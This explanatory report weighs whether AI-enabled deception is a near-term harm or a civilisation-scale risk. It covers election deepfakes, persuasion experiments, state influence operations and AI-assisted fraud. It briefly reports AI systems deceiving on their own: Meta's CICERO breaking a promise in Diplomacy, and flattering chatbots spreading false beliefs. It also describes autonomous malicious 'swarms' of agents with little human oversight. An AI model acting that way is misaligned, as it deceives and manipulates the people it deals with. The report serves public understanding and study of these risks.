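# AI deception and manipulation: near-term harm or civilisation-scale risk?

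## What "short-term" and "long-term" mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write arguments, hold conversations, copy a person's voice and produce video of events that never happened. People use them to mislead voters, customers and strangers. Hardly anyone disputes this, but researchers, officials and campaigners disagree about whether it is fraud and dirty campaigning with better tools or the start of damage that a society, perhaps the whole species, could not undo. They often call the first a short-term concern and the second a long-term one, but these labels combine several different questions.

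In March 2026, for example, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, released an online advertisement against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, Dale's report for CNN, describes the advertisement. For most of its 85 seconds, a deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation) of Talarico looks into the camera and reads from tweets that the real Talarico wrote years earlier about race, religion and transgender issues. Between tweets it adds remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching", which there is no evidence Talarico ever made. The words "AI GENERATED" stay in a bottom corner almost throughout, but they are small and mostly faint, and Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, missed them on first viewing. A person familiar with the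 committee's thinking replied that the advertisement used Talarico's real words and that the committee had only visualised them.

Ken Paxton, who became the Republican nominee, later ran his own advertisement with a synthetic Talarico. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) found that it combined real remarks, altered some of the wording and removed some of the context. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) cited a Wesleyan Media Project count of $137 million spent nationwide on 220 AI-generated advertisements by 11 October. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that the final total was more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024, and that Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the advertisements. Talarico beat Paxton by 12 points (Mesa, 2026, *How Talarico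 beat Musk's millions in Texas*).

The result can seem reassuring, because one party relied heavily on AI-generated ads, often targeted Talarico, and lost to him comfortably. Javaid's (2026) NPR article, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, took that view of the ads' effect. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, had told Walker in September that Paxton might do better to use the quotations without AI, since both left and right distrust it. One of the cruder falsehoods of the race needed no special technology. Paxton's campaign fuelled a rumour that Talarico was in a mental hospital in Ohio, which Mesa writes was discredited within hours.

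Others saw the same advertisements as a beginning. Zach Dembo, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Kentucky whom another group had deepfaked, called such images "the beginning of a very dangerous path for our democracy", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that the main harm is that wrongdoers can dismiss a genuine recording as fake (an advantage called the liar's dividend), rather than that viewers believe fakes. A 12-point win is no evidence against that. It is also weak evidence about the advertisements' effect on votes, because Republicans lost up and down the ballot that year and nobody knows what the margin in Texas would have been without the advertisements. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning to use the tools. So people can accept every fact in the case and still disagree, because much of the disagreement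 is about what will happen next.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Most AI researchers use "persuasion" broadly, to mean changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes it from coercion, which works by threats or irresistible incentives, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. The target of persuasion can, at least in theory, resist. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases, emotions or misleading information and so degrades the person's ability to decide.

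Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief in pursuit of a goal other than the truth. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it in similar words.

Scholars disagree about how these terms relate. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief, as do Jones and Bergen (2024) in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. Park and colleagues define deception without reference to hidden influence or exploited weakness. Some philosophers use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion, which would make "manipulative persuasion" a contradiction. Scholars agree more widely that manipulation does not require a falsehood, since a manipulator can play on someone's grief or fear to get them to act using only true statements.

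The Talarico advertisement contains all of these. Viewers who missed the label were deceived into believing that the candidate had recorded it himself. Even those who read the label may have come away disliking Talarico more. Cailin O'Connor, an epistemologist at UC Irvine, told Walker that the emotional impact of seeing a public figure behave badly can outlast the knowledge that the footage is synthetic. That would be manipulation without deception, and no label would prevent it. If the committee had printed the same tweets with their dates and context, it would have been giving voters evidence.

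Jones and Bergen defend a broad meaning of "persuasion" partly on practical grounds. A person or chatbot instructed to change someone's mind will usually mix good reasons with tricks, and there may be no clear line between the two, as when a speaker selects only the true facts that favour one side. A study that reports a persuasive effect has therefore not shown that anyone was misled, since some of the effect may come from people hearing a good argument for the first time.

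A separate literature covers AI systems that themselves deceive, as distinct from people using AI to deceive. A leading example in Park and colleagues' survey is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy* and trained to be largely honest. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would help defend those waters. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, count a signal as AI deception only if it actually or potentially benefits the system that sends it. The Talarico deepfake does not meet that test, because any benefit went to the committee. Jones and Bergen draw a similar line between misuse, where a person intends harm, and misalignment, where harm arises without the user intending it. Chatbots that flatter their users are hard to place in either category, because they can spread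 false beliefs without anyone having planned it.

### Four questions inside one distinction

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that AI ethics researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" inconsistently, sometimes within a single text. One guide they cite defines near-term issues by date, as those society already faces, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, each a sliding scale: capabilities (from today's systems to far more advanced ones), impacts (from soon to far in the future), certainty (from well understood to speculative) and extremity (from harms of every size to chiefly the very large).

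Mixing them up leads people to answer arguments nobody made. Prunkl and Whittlestone recount an exchange in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni attacked Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon.

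Disputes about deception involve four questions that partly overlap with Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions: when the harm comes, how large it is, whether it can be reversed, and how certain it is. Reversibility is not one of their dimensions, though they note that writers sometimes use "long-term" to mean that consequences last. This report treats it separately because much depends on whether people find out that they have been deceived while they can still act on it. Their capabilities dimension fits within the question of timing, provided we remember that today's systems can do harm that only appears much later, a combination that Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected.

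Four examples show how the answers differ. In one, the voice-clone scam, a caller imitates a relative's voice and asks for money.

| Example | When | How large | Reversible? | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A voice-clone scam | Now | One household or firm | For society, yes; for the victim, sometimes | Such frauds already happen |
| A faked election video | Now | One contest, and perhaps who governs | The false belief, often; the result, rarely before the next election | The videos are real; their effect on votes is in doubt |
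| A decade of falling trust | Under way, with the worst of it later | A whole society | Disputed | The decline is well attested; AI's share in it is not |
| A regime that controls belief permanently | Years or decades off, if ever | A nation or all of humanity | No, by definition | Speculative |

The scam and the permanent regime are probably what most people picture when they hear "short-term" and "long-term", and the labels fit them well enough. Falling trust fits neither label. It is happening now and could matter a great deal, but nobody can yet say whether trust will recover. Persily claims only that Americans are already losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI "exacerbates that trend". Someone who calls this short-term because it has started need not disagree with someone who calls it long-term because of where it might lead.

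Even the faked video is hard to score. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account posing as a news service of the broadcaster RTÉ posted a false bulletin in which the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrew from the race. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports almost 30,000 views over nearly 12 hours. Art O'Leary, the head of the Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught the video within minutes and that "the system worked with Meta", a remark quoted in RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. Both accounts can be true, since the office could have spotted the video within minutes and still waited hours for its removal. Whether half a day counts as quick depends on how close the vote is, because a delay that leaves weeks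 for corrections in the middle of a campaign would leave no time on polling day.

### Existential risk and risk factors

The gravest claims about AI deception use a vocabulary that comes largely from two philosophers. In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord refined and popularised the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), defining an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and added the notion of a risk factor. Extinction is the clearest example, but Ord also includes a collapse of civilisation from which no recovery is possible and a dystopia that humanity can never leave. The permanent regime in the table would be such a dystopia if it ruled the whole world. Because the loss must be permanent, a disaster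 that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants fully recovered, though it would be among the worst events in history. "Civilisation-scale risk" is a looser term for a risk of very large damage to humanity as a whole that is hard or impossible to reverse. Existential risk is its extreme case.

A risk factor makes catastrophes more likely or harder to prevent without itself causing one. Ord's leading example is war between great powers, which need not end civilisation but could hasten the building of weapons that might, and would wreck the cooperation needed to control them. Someone who calls AI deception an existential risk may therefore mean that it could by itself produce a permanent disaster, or that it would leave people less able to deal with some other one, such as a pandemic in which half the public rejects genuine evidence as fake.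 The second claim is much easier to believe, but almost any social ill raises the odds of catastrophe a little, so the claim is informative only with some estimate of how much AI deception raises them.

### How to read the size of an effect

Evidence on how well AI persuades comes mostly from experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to receive a message or to a comparison group, then ask everyone the same question. Suppose the answers run from 0 (wholly against a policy) to 100 (wholly for it), and the average is 50 in the comparison group and 54 in the message group. The effect is 4 percentage points. Researchers use the same unit for shares of people, so if 40% of the comparison group and 44% of the message group intend to vote for a candidate, the effect is also 4 points. That result means four more people in every hundred back the candidate, whereas the 4-point rise in average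 support for the policy may mean only that many people warmed to it slightly, without any of them changing their vote.

In a two-way race, each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so a candidate trailing by 12 points wins only if a little over 6% of all voters switch to them.

Some studies report their results in standard deviations (SD) instead. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If answers on the 0-to-100 scale have an SD of 25, the 4-point shift is 4 ÷ 25 = 0.16 SD. A shift of 0.24 steps on another study's seven-step scale, with an SD of 1.5 steps, is also 0.16 SD, so the two results can be compared. A shift of that size moves the average person from the middle of the comparison group to a position above about 56% of it. The conversion can mislead,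 because on a topic where people already largely agree and the SD is only 10, the same 4 points become 0.4 SD and the effect looks much larger.

Both measures describe people who received the message. If only 5% of voters receive it, a 4-point effect on them moves the whole electorate by 0.2 points. The share of people who receive a message is called its exposure, and much of the disagreement over present-day harm is about exposure rather than how persuasive the messages are.

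### Four views

People hold roughly four positions on these questions. Some think the harms are limited and that institutions and ordinary scepticism can manage them. Others think the harms are serious now and should take priority over more speculative dangers. A third group thinks present harms add up to a civilisation-scale risk. This risk is accumulative, meaning that many smaller disruptions build until something triggers collapse, whereas a decisive risk would arrive in one overwhelming event. A fourth group thinks the main danger is far more persuasive future AI, which could cause lock-in, a state in which argument, elections and revolt can no longer change beliefs, values or rulers.

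## The view that the harms are limited

In 2023, when headlines were predicting a "tech-enabled Armageddon", Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that generative AI would do little to make misinformation worse. Simon studies AI and news at Oxford, and Altay and Mercier study misinformation and how people decide whom to believe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached much the same conclusion. Between them, the five list sexual deepfakes, child abuse images, scams and identity theft as real dangers of AI, but they expect AI-made political falsehoods to change few minds or votes.

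### Supply, demand and attention

Before chatbots, anyone could already lie about a politician by typing a false sentence or putting a new caption on an old photograph. Making falsehoods easier to produce leads people to consume more of them only if falsehoods were scarce before, or if some people wanted more than they could find. Simon, Altay and Mercier see no evidence of either. False stories are plentiful and usually free to read, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small group of very active users reads most of them. The same stories are available to everyone, but these users tend to trust institutions less and be more partisan. Conspiracy theories offer a rough check on the argument, since they are easy to find in every country but more popular in the more corrupt ones.

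A false video also has to compete for attention with entertainment, real news and other false videos. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution is the bottleneck, because AI cuts the cost of making a fake to almost nothing but does not make it cheaper to get people to watch it. Since most people get their news from a handful of large outlets, they are unlikely to see even a well-made fake on an obscure account.

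Simon, Altay and Mercier note that AI can also improve reliable news, which people read far more than false news. If someone reads 100 reliable articles for every false one, making the reliable articles 1% more appealing adds as much reading as making the false ones twice as appealing. They estimate that AI would have to help misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it helps reliable content before the harm outweighed the benefit. This assumes that every article matters equally, but just before a vote, a fake notice that a candidate has withdrawn may do more harm than one reliable article does good.

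People who consume false political content mostly agree with it already. In 2024 Donald Trump shared pictures of Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, many of them AI-generated. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that two of the images showed a real Trump supporter, and that a campaign could have staged the rest by handing out shirts at a rally. People who like a story will accept crude images that support it, so a forger gains little by making the images more realistic.

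According to Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), who shares a video also matters more than how real it looks. People will believe a low-quality clip from the BBC over a sharp one from a stranger, and AI can do little to make the stranger more trustworthy. An episode in the Texas Senate race casts some doubt on this last point. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, a Russia-linked and probably AI-made video falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its claims, as Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). This does not prove that voters believed the claims, but someone who would ignore an anonymous account might well trust an answer from Google.

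### Why political views are hard to move

Even when a message reaches someone, it usually doesn't change their vote. Simon and Altay cite a 2017 review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 40 field experiments in the United States, which put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found minimal effects. Simon and Altay also doubt that an AI companion would change its user's politics, because there is little evidence that human partners change each other's. Couples tend to agree on politics because people choose partners who share their views.

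However, these studies tested advertisements and human campaigners, not chatbots, which can answer each objection as it comes up. Newer results have also superseded Simon and Altay's (2025) claim that AI was not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was also more persuasive in conversation than professional canvassers and champion debaters.

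Propaganda can also succeed without changing anyone's mind. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, describe Russian operations that mostly try to change what people talk about. Patrick Warren, Darren Linvill and their co-authors traced one such campaign's invented stories about Ukraine's president through social media and into Google searches. Simon and Altay accept that media can set the agenda this way, but they class it among the smaller, indirect effects. Evidence that votes are hard to switch does little to establish whether propaganda can change what people talk about.

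### The 78 election deepfakes

The elections of 2024 were the first big test of these arguments. Kapoor and Narayanan took all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of known uses of AI in that year's elections worldwide, and sorted them by intent. They counted a fabricated clip of a candidate as deceptive, but not a parody, an openly AI-translated speech or a chatbot's unintended error. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases, half the total. For instance, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to read typed messages to voters.

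For the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to use a hired actor instead of AI. They had first written that most of the uses were not deceptive, but later corrected this to half, or 39 of 74 without four financial scams.

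Other counts from 2024 also found few AI fakes. The News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the US election, found "cheap fakes", such as crude edits and pictures taken out of context, seven times as often as AI-made content. Simon and Altay cite a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, of which about 1% contained AI-made material. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which used another database, also found that only a fraction of political deepfakes were deceptive.

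A list of known cases is a poor guide to the unknown ones, since it would not include a fake that fooled everybody. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have many gaps. Their cost comparison also considers only one fake at a time. A few hundred dollars will pay for one false recording, but that is far less than a separate conversation with each of a million voters would cost. The figures are also out of date, because American campaigns spent much more on AI-generated advertisements in 2026.

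*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes that cost and distribution explain why deception was so limited. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators kept their use of AI obvious or flattering to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If that is right, the limit depends on laws and social norms, which can change quickly. The Republican committee that made an AI-generated Talarico deliver invented remarks was evidently willing to risk its reputation.

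### Earlier alarms

People have feared new media many times before. In 1912 a bill in the United States would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent. After 2016 many people came to believe that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had swung both the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election through microtargeting, which means using personal data to send people messages tailored to their traits or interests. Simon writes in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that critics said at the time that the claim was mostly marketing hype, and that later research largely supported them. Companies that sell influence profit from exaggerating it, and Simon and Altay suspect that parts of the AI industry do the same.

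GPT-2 was another false alarm. OpenAI held back the most capable versions of this early text generator in 2019, partly because people might use it to produce misinformation. When Meta openly released the far more powerful LLaMA in 2023, news outlets again reported fears of a flood of misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan have seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion from either model, and they don't think it is only a matter of time until better technology changes this.

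Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, was among the sceptics in 2019 but has since changed his mind. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) recalls representing Google at a dinner OpenAI held to discuss GPT-2, which he attended to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 harmed nobody, but Carlini now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons", because the model was too incompetent to do damage. In his view, the people who worried about its successors had the better argument.

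Carlini's point is a good one, and it means that a past false alarm is reassuring only if the reason it was false still holds. The false alarm over GPT-2 therefore offers little reassurance, because GPT-2 was weak and today's models are not. With Cambridge Analytica, the method itself seems to have been weak. When the UK's AI Security Institute and others tested 19 models on more than 42,000 people, tailoring the arguments to the person still did little, whereas packing in facts did a lot, as Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. The Cambridge Analytica episode is still a fair warning against fears of personalised propaganda, but it gives no reason to dismiss persuasion by other means. LLaMA is harder to place. It was much stronger than GPT-2, yet its release brought no visible wave of persuasion, which supports the emphasis on demand. But it too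 was far weaker than the models of 2026.

### How the view has changed

By September 2026 Simon fully accepted that AI persuades well, at least in experiments. Simon now calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and considers it harder to get someone's attention and harder still to shift a view they already hold. This case is more modest than the one from 2023, and probably sounder. Even some people who worry about future AI agree with it for the present. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, that covert persuasion by a chatbot barely changed users' political views.

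One figure in Simon's essay weakens the older argument that the cost of distribution cancels out AI's advantage. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot can persuade a voter for between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. If they are right, the view that the harms are limited depends more heavily on how few people will talk politics with a chatbot.

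In an earlier essay for Transformer, an online publication about AI, Simon argued that the main danger lay in how governments, politicians, platforms and news organisations use AI themselves. In many countries people already distrust these institutions, dislike their use of AI and expect it to make them worse. Careless use could reduce trust further, even when the institutions mean well. Simon thinks democracy could suffer if people merely believed that AI was spoiling the news or rigging elections, "even if this is not or barely happening". Exaggerated warnings presumably encourage that belief. Simon, Altay and Mercier had cautioned in 2023 that such warnings could reduce trust in accurate news.

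The 2023 article credits journalists, fact-checkers and other experts with keeping misinformation rare in rich democracies, and the 2025 article's argument depends on people turning to a few trusted sources. If those sources squander their credibility, the public also loses its main defence against deliberate lies. The AI tools that repeated the Talarico smear came from Google and Microsoft, whose search engines many people would use to check such a story.

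Simon has therefore moved some way towards the accumulative view. Like its proponents, Simon describes many small losses that leave a society more fragile, and calls the result "brittle", which suggests that a later shock could break it. But Simon is writing about democracies and does not say that the erosion would end in collapse or that trust could never recover. Simon also puts more blame on elected leaders who break the rule of law with impunity than on AI, and calls persuasive AI "the least of anyone's problems" by comparison. One can accept all of this and still reject the idea of a civilisation-scale risk, because establishing that risk would also require showing that lost trust stays lost and that losing it makes some larger disaster more likely.

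### What the view predicts

If these writers are right, the supply of AI-made falsehoods can keep growing while people consume barely more of them, and committed partisans will still consume most of them. Models that do better in paid experiments should make little difference in ordinary life, and election results should look normal. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters in 2024, there would have been clearer traces, such as gaps between polls and results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, applied a similar test to the 2026 midterms and found that the Republicans, who did most of the AI advertising, did worse than their polls in key races.

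This test can detect only large effects, because polls often miss by a few points for reasons unrelated to AI. If one voter in a hundred switched sides, that could decide a close race without anyone noticing the cause. Simon and Altay concede that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. Normal-looking elections therefore cannot prove them right, but repeated late swings towards whichever side used more AI would be strong evidence against them. Simon's argument about institutions leads to a separate prediction, that trust should fall furthest where newsrooms and governments use AI carelessly, whether or not deepfakes are common there.

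The view is also best supported for rich democracies. Simon, Altay and Mercier said that they could not rule out greater harm elsewhere, where there was less data. They set aside the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". By 2025 Simon and Altay thought the idea worth a full discussion, though they still expected people's ordinary scepticism to protect them. AI companions are probably the hardest test for the view, because their users already give them the attention that other persuaders struggle to get.

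## The view that the harms are serious now and should come first

Even writers who expect AI-made falsehoods to change few votes count scams, identity theft and sexual deepfakes among AI's real dangers. Others add organised political deception to that list and argue that lawmakers, police and technology companies should deal with these harms before more speculative ones. Most countries already have laws against fraud and impersonation, which prosecutors can use without settling whether AI could cause human extinction. On this view, the task is to enforce those laws and fill the gaps in them.

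The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute that works on elections, takes this practical approach. Its tests showed that AI tools would readily make false election images. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) writes that the Center's researchers want AI companies, among other things, to give a chatbot's fast mode the same safeguards as its slow one and to make tools refuse a request outright instead of drawing an altered version. One tool drew a requested scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, and a second tool put the ballots back on request. Ahmed thinks companies can fix much of this with modest changes.

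The best-known proponents of this view in AI ethics are probably Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote an influential 2021 critique of large language models (the systems behind chatbots). In March 2023 they replied jointly to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from what people and companies do with it. They counted the spread of synthetic media among those harms and wanted regulation to make clear when people are looking at it.

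Scholars of democracy fit this view less neatly. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, argue that attention should now move from the 2024 elections to longer-term risks, such as the concentration of wealth and power behind a democratic façade and the further weakening of trustworthy sources of information. But these are familiar kinds of political and economic danger, and Jackson and Woolley propose a political remedy, that policymakers should rely less on the perspectives of people in the industry.

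### What AI changes for the deceiver

Suppose someone wants to turn readers in ten countries against a war. Without AI, they would have to pay writers for every article and comment. A language model makes each additional message almost free, so they can afford to target small groups that were never worth paying a writer to reach. It also removes much of the language barrier. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, named volume and better translation as the benefits for operators but, like Kapoor and Narayanan, saw distribution as their main problem (Michigan Public, 2024).

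False personas are one attempt to solve that problem. A reader may ignore an anonymous account but listen to a freelance journalist with a biography, a photograph and two years of articles. Maintaining such a character used to require a person who wrote well in the right language and remembered what the character had said. A model can do most of that work. It can also answer objections, whereas older automated accounts mostly repeated fixed text. Software can record which answers people share and use more of them.

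Running many accounts lets one operator fake independent agreement, which a good writer with a single account cannot do. People reasonably give more weight to a view when several others seem to have reached it separately. If twenty members of a local forum complain about the same polling station, a reader may conclude that something is wrong there, even if one person wrote all twenty complaints. Platforms have traditionally caught such networks by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, such as those that post identical text at the same moment. AI lets the operator give each account its own style and timetable.

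Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe where this could lead in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that can plan and carry out a series of actions) that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

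The article is a synthesis and a warning, not an experiment. Its evidence concerns individual features, and it identifies no operation that has all five. In studies it cites, people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones, and conversations with a model shifted deep-seated beliefs in the laboratory. It also cites the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network is probably aimed at the software that gathers text for training AI models, so that later chatbots will repeat its claims.

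Most of the rest is forecast. Schroeder and colleagues expect one operator could run thousands of personas and test millions of small variations in wording. The false consensus this creates could weaken confidence in courts and electoral commissions until voters accept a postponed election. They call these pathways "conditional claims" and say the outcome depends on how platforms rank and moderate posts. Some of the components have improved since they wrote, but nobody has shown the whole chain works.

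In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter with human staff. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues use the case to illustrate the limits of human labour, which AI would remove. But if the sceptics are right about demand, producing more content would not have helped much. A swarm of AI agents would have to gain acceptance in communities that the Russian accounts never reached. This is possible, since an agent can spend months posing as an ordinary member of a group, but this step has the least evidence behind it.

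One of their forecasts is that thousands of AI personas could harass a journalist or an official, adjusting the abuse to the target's responses, until the person leaves public life. Such a campaign does not depend on persuasion, so it would succeed even if no onlooker believed it.

### The seven journalists who did not exist

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a network the company named "Bogus Bylines". People in Iran had used ChatGPT to help place articles under the names of invented Western journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that OpenAI found almost 100 articles on roughly a dozen sites, published from July 2025 to October 2026, and that they became more frequent after the war between the United States and Iran began.

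The work resembled that of a real freelance writer. The operators invented seven writers, most of them supposedly American, and had ChatGPT write their biographies. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), they then instructed it in Persian to polish English articles, fit them to each publication's submission rules and draft the messages to editors. They later generated social media comments, some promoting the articles. They also used ChatGPT to write internal progress reports.

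One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", had accounts on X and Instagram. Both platforms publish some information about where an account is run from, and Instagram listed the Hoskins account as being in Iran. By then, editors had already accepted his work. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a column in a small Florida newspaper in which "Hoskins" warned Americans about the consequences of the war.

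Most of the articles that reporters have described were commentary on real events, though Ahmed calls the output "fabricated news stories". "Noah Lamington" wrote about the dispute over drafting ultra-Orthodox Israelis into the army. "Hoskins" discussed France's decision to bar the Israeli politician Itamar Ben Gvir and expressed support for Israel's security. i24NEWS found many of the arguments nuanced. The operators invented the writers. Readers thought they were hearing from an independent American rather than a covert Iranian operation, and would presumably have read the same argument more warily had they known. Even a line-by-line fact-check might have found little to correct in such an article, so the defence has to come from editors checking that contributors exist.

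The size of the audience is uncertain because no public figure shows how many people opened any of the articles. Middle East Monitor, a London-based site with nearly two million Facebook followers, published at least 21 of them under four of the names, but follower counts don't measure readership. "Hoskins" appeared on the American site Daily Kos, but only in a community section where anyone can post without an editor's review, as NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) points out. The social media comments drew few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

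The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI rated the operation four on a six-point scale of impact because it had placed material in established outlets. OpenAI had given the lowest rating to an earlier Iranian operation, STORM-2035, whose typical posts on X had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. The invented journalists did better than invented social media users, and reaching a real publication's audience partly solved Nimmo's problem of distribution. But the scale tracks how far material spreads, so a high rating is not evidence that anyone changed their mind, and nobody appears to have measured whether they did.

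The operators' accounts of their success are weak evidence. OpenAI said this campaign and a Russian one it exposed at the same time used "questionable or outright deceitful methodologies" to exaggerate their results. The Iranian network looked to OpenAI like a commercial firm working for hire, which would have had an obvious reason to impress its client.

How much of this needed AI is also in dispute. OpenAI thought that both operations closely resembled operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier, and it compared the seven writers to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist whom a Russian campaign created in 2017. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians, because it gave them prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled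 to produce a few years earlier. Both can be right, since Russia could already create an Alice Donovan in 2017, and AI may mainly have allowed a smaller or less fluent organisation to create seven.

This was not a swarm by Schroeder and colleagues' definition. It had lasting identities and worked across several platforms, but people directed it, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the personas adapted to readers on their own. The Russian campaign fit the definition even less. Its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, but one of those reports appeared to describe the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had come across. The operators claimed in it that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that honoured a Ukrainian nationalist. A Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly to news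 of one of the events.

These cases partly support the idea that ordinary enforcement can work. OpenAI could investigate because the operators had typed their plans into its product, and Middle East Monitor said it had removed articles and was reviewing how it accepts opinion pieces. But the network had been publishing for 15 months by then. An operator who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer leaves no such record with an AI company, so the next investigation may have to start from the articles.

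### Fraud and its victims

There is much less doubt about harm in cases of fraud, where the money lost shows that the deception worked. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of senior colleagues.

Criminals also use AI for more routine tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to support investment, romance and gambling schemes and to impersonate law enforcement. It notes that such groups rarely keep to one type of scam. AI helps scammers in the same way it helps propagandists, mainly by providing cheap, fluent conversation in the target's language. But fraudsters need much less from the technology, because a scam that fools one person in ten thousand can still be profitable, while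 a propaganda campaign must sway thousands of people to change an election.

Official statistics are a better guide to the scale of internet crime than to AI's part in it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, a third more than the year before. That total covers all internet crime, with or without AI, and leaves out losses that victims did not report. If, for illustration, AI had played a part in 5% of the recorded losses, that would be about $830 million in one year. Even an accurate share would not measure the damage AI caused, because some of those victims would have lost their money to a human caller anyway. Victims also often cannot tell whether a voice or message was synthetic, so any count based on their reports is uncertain.

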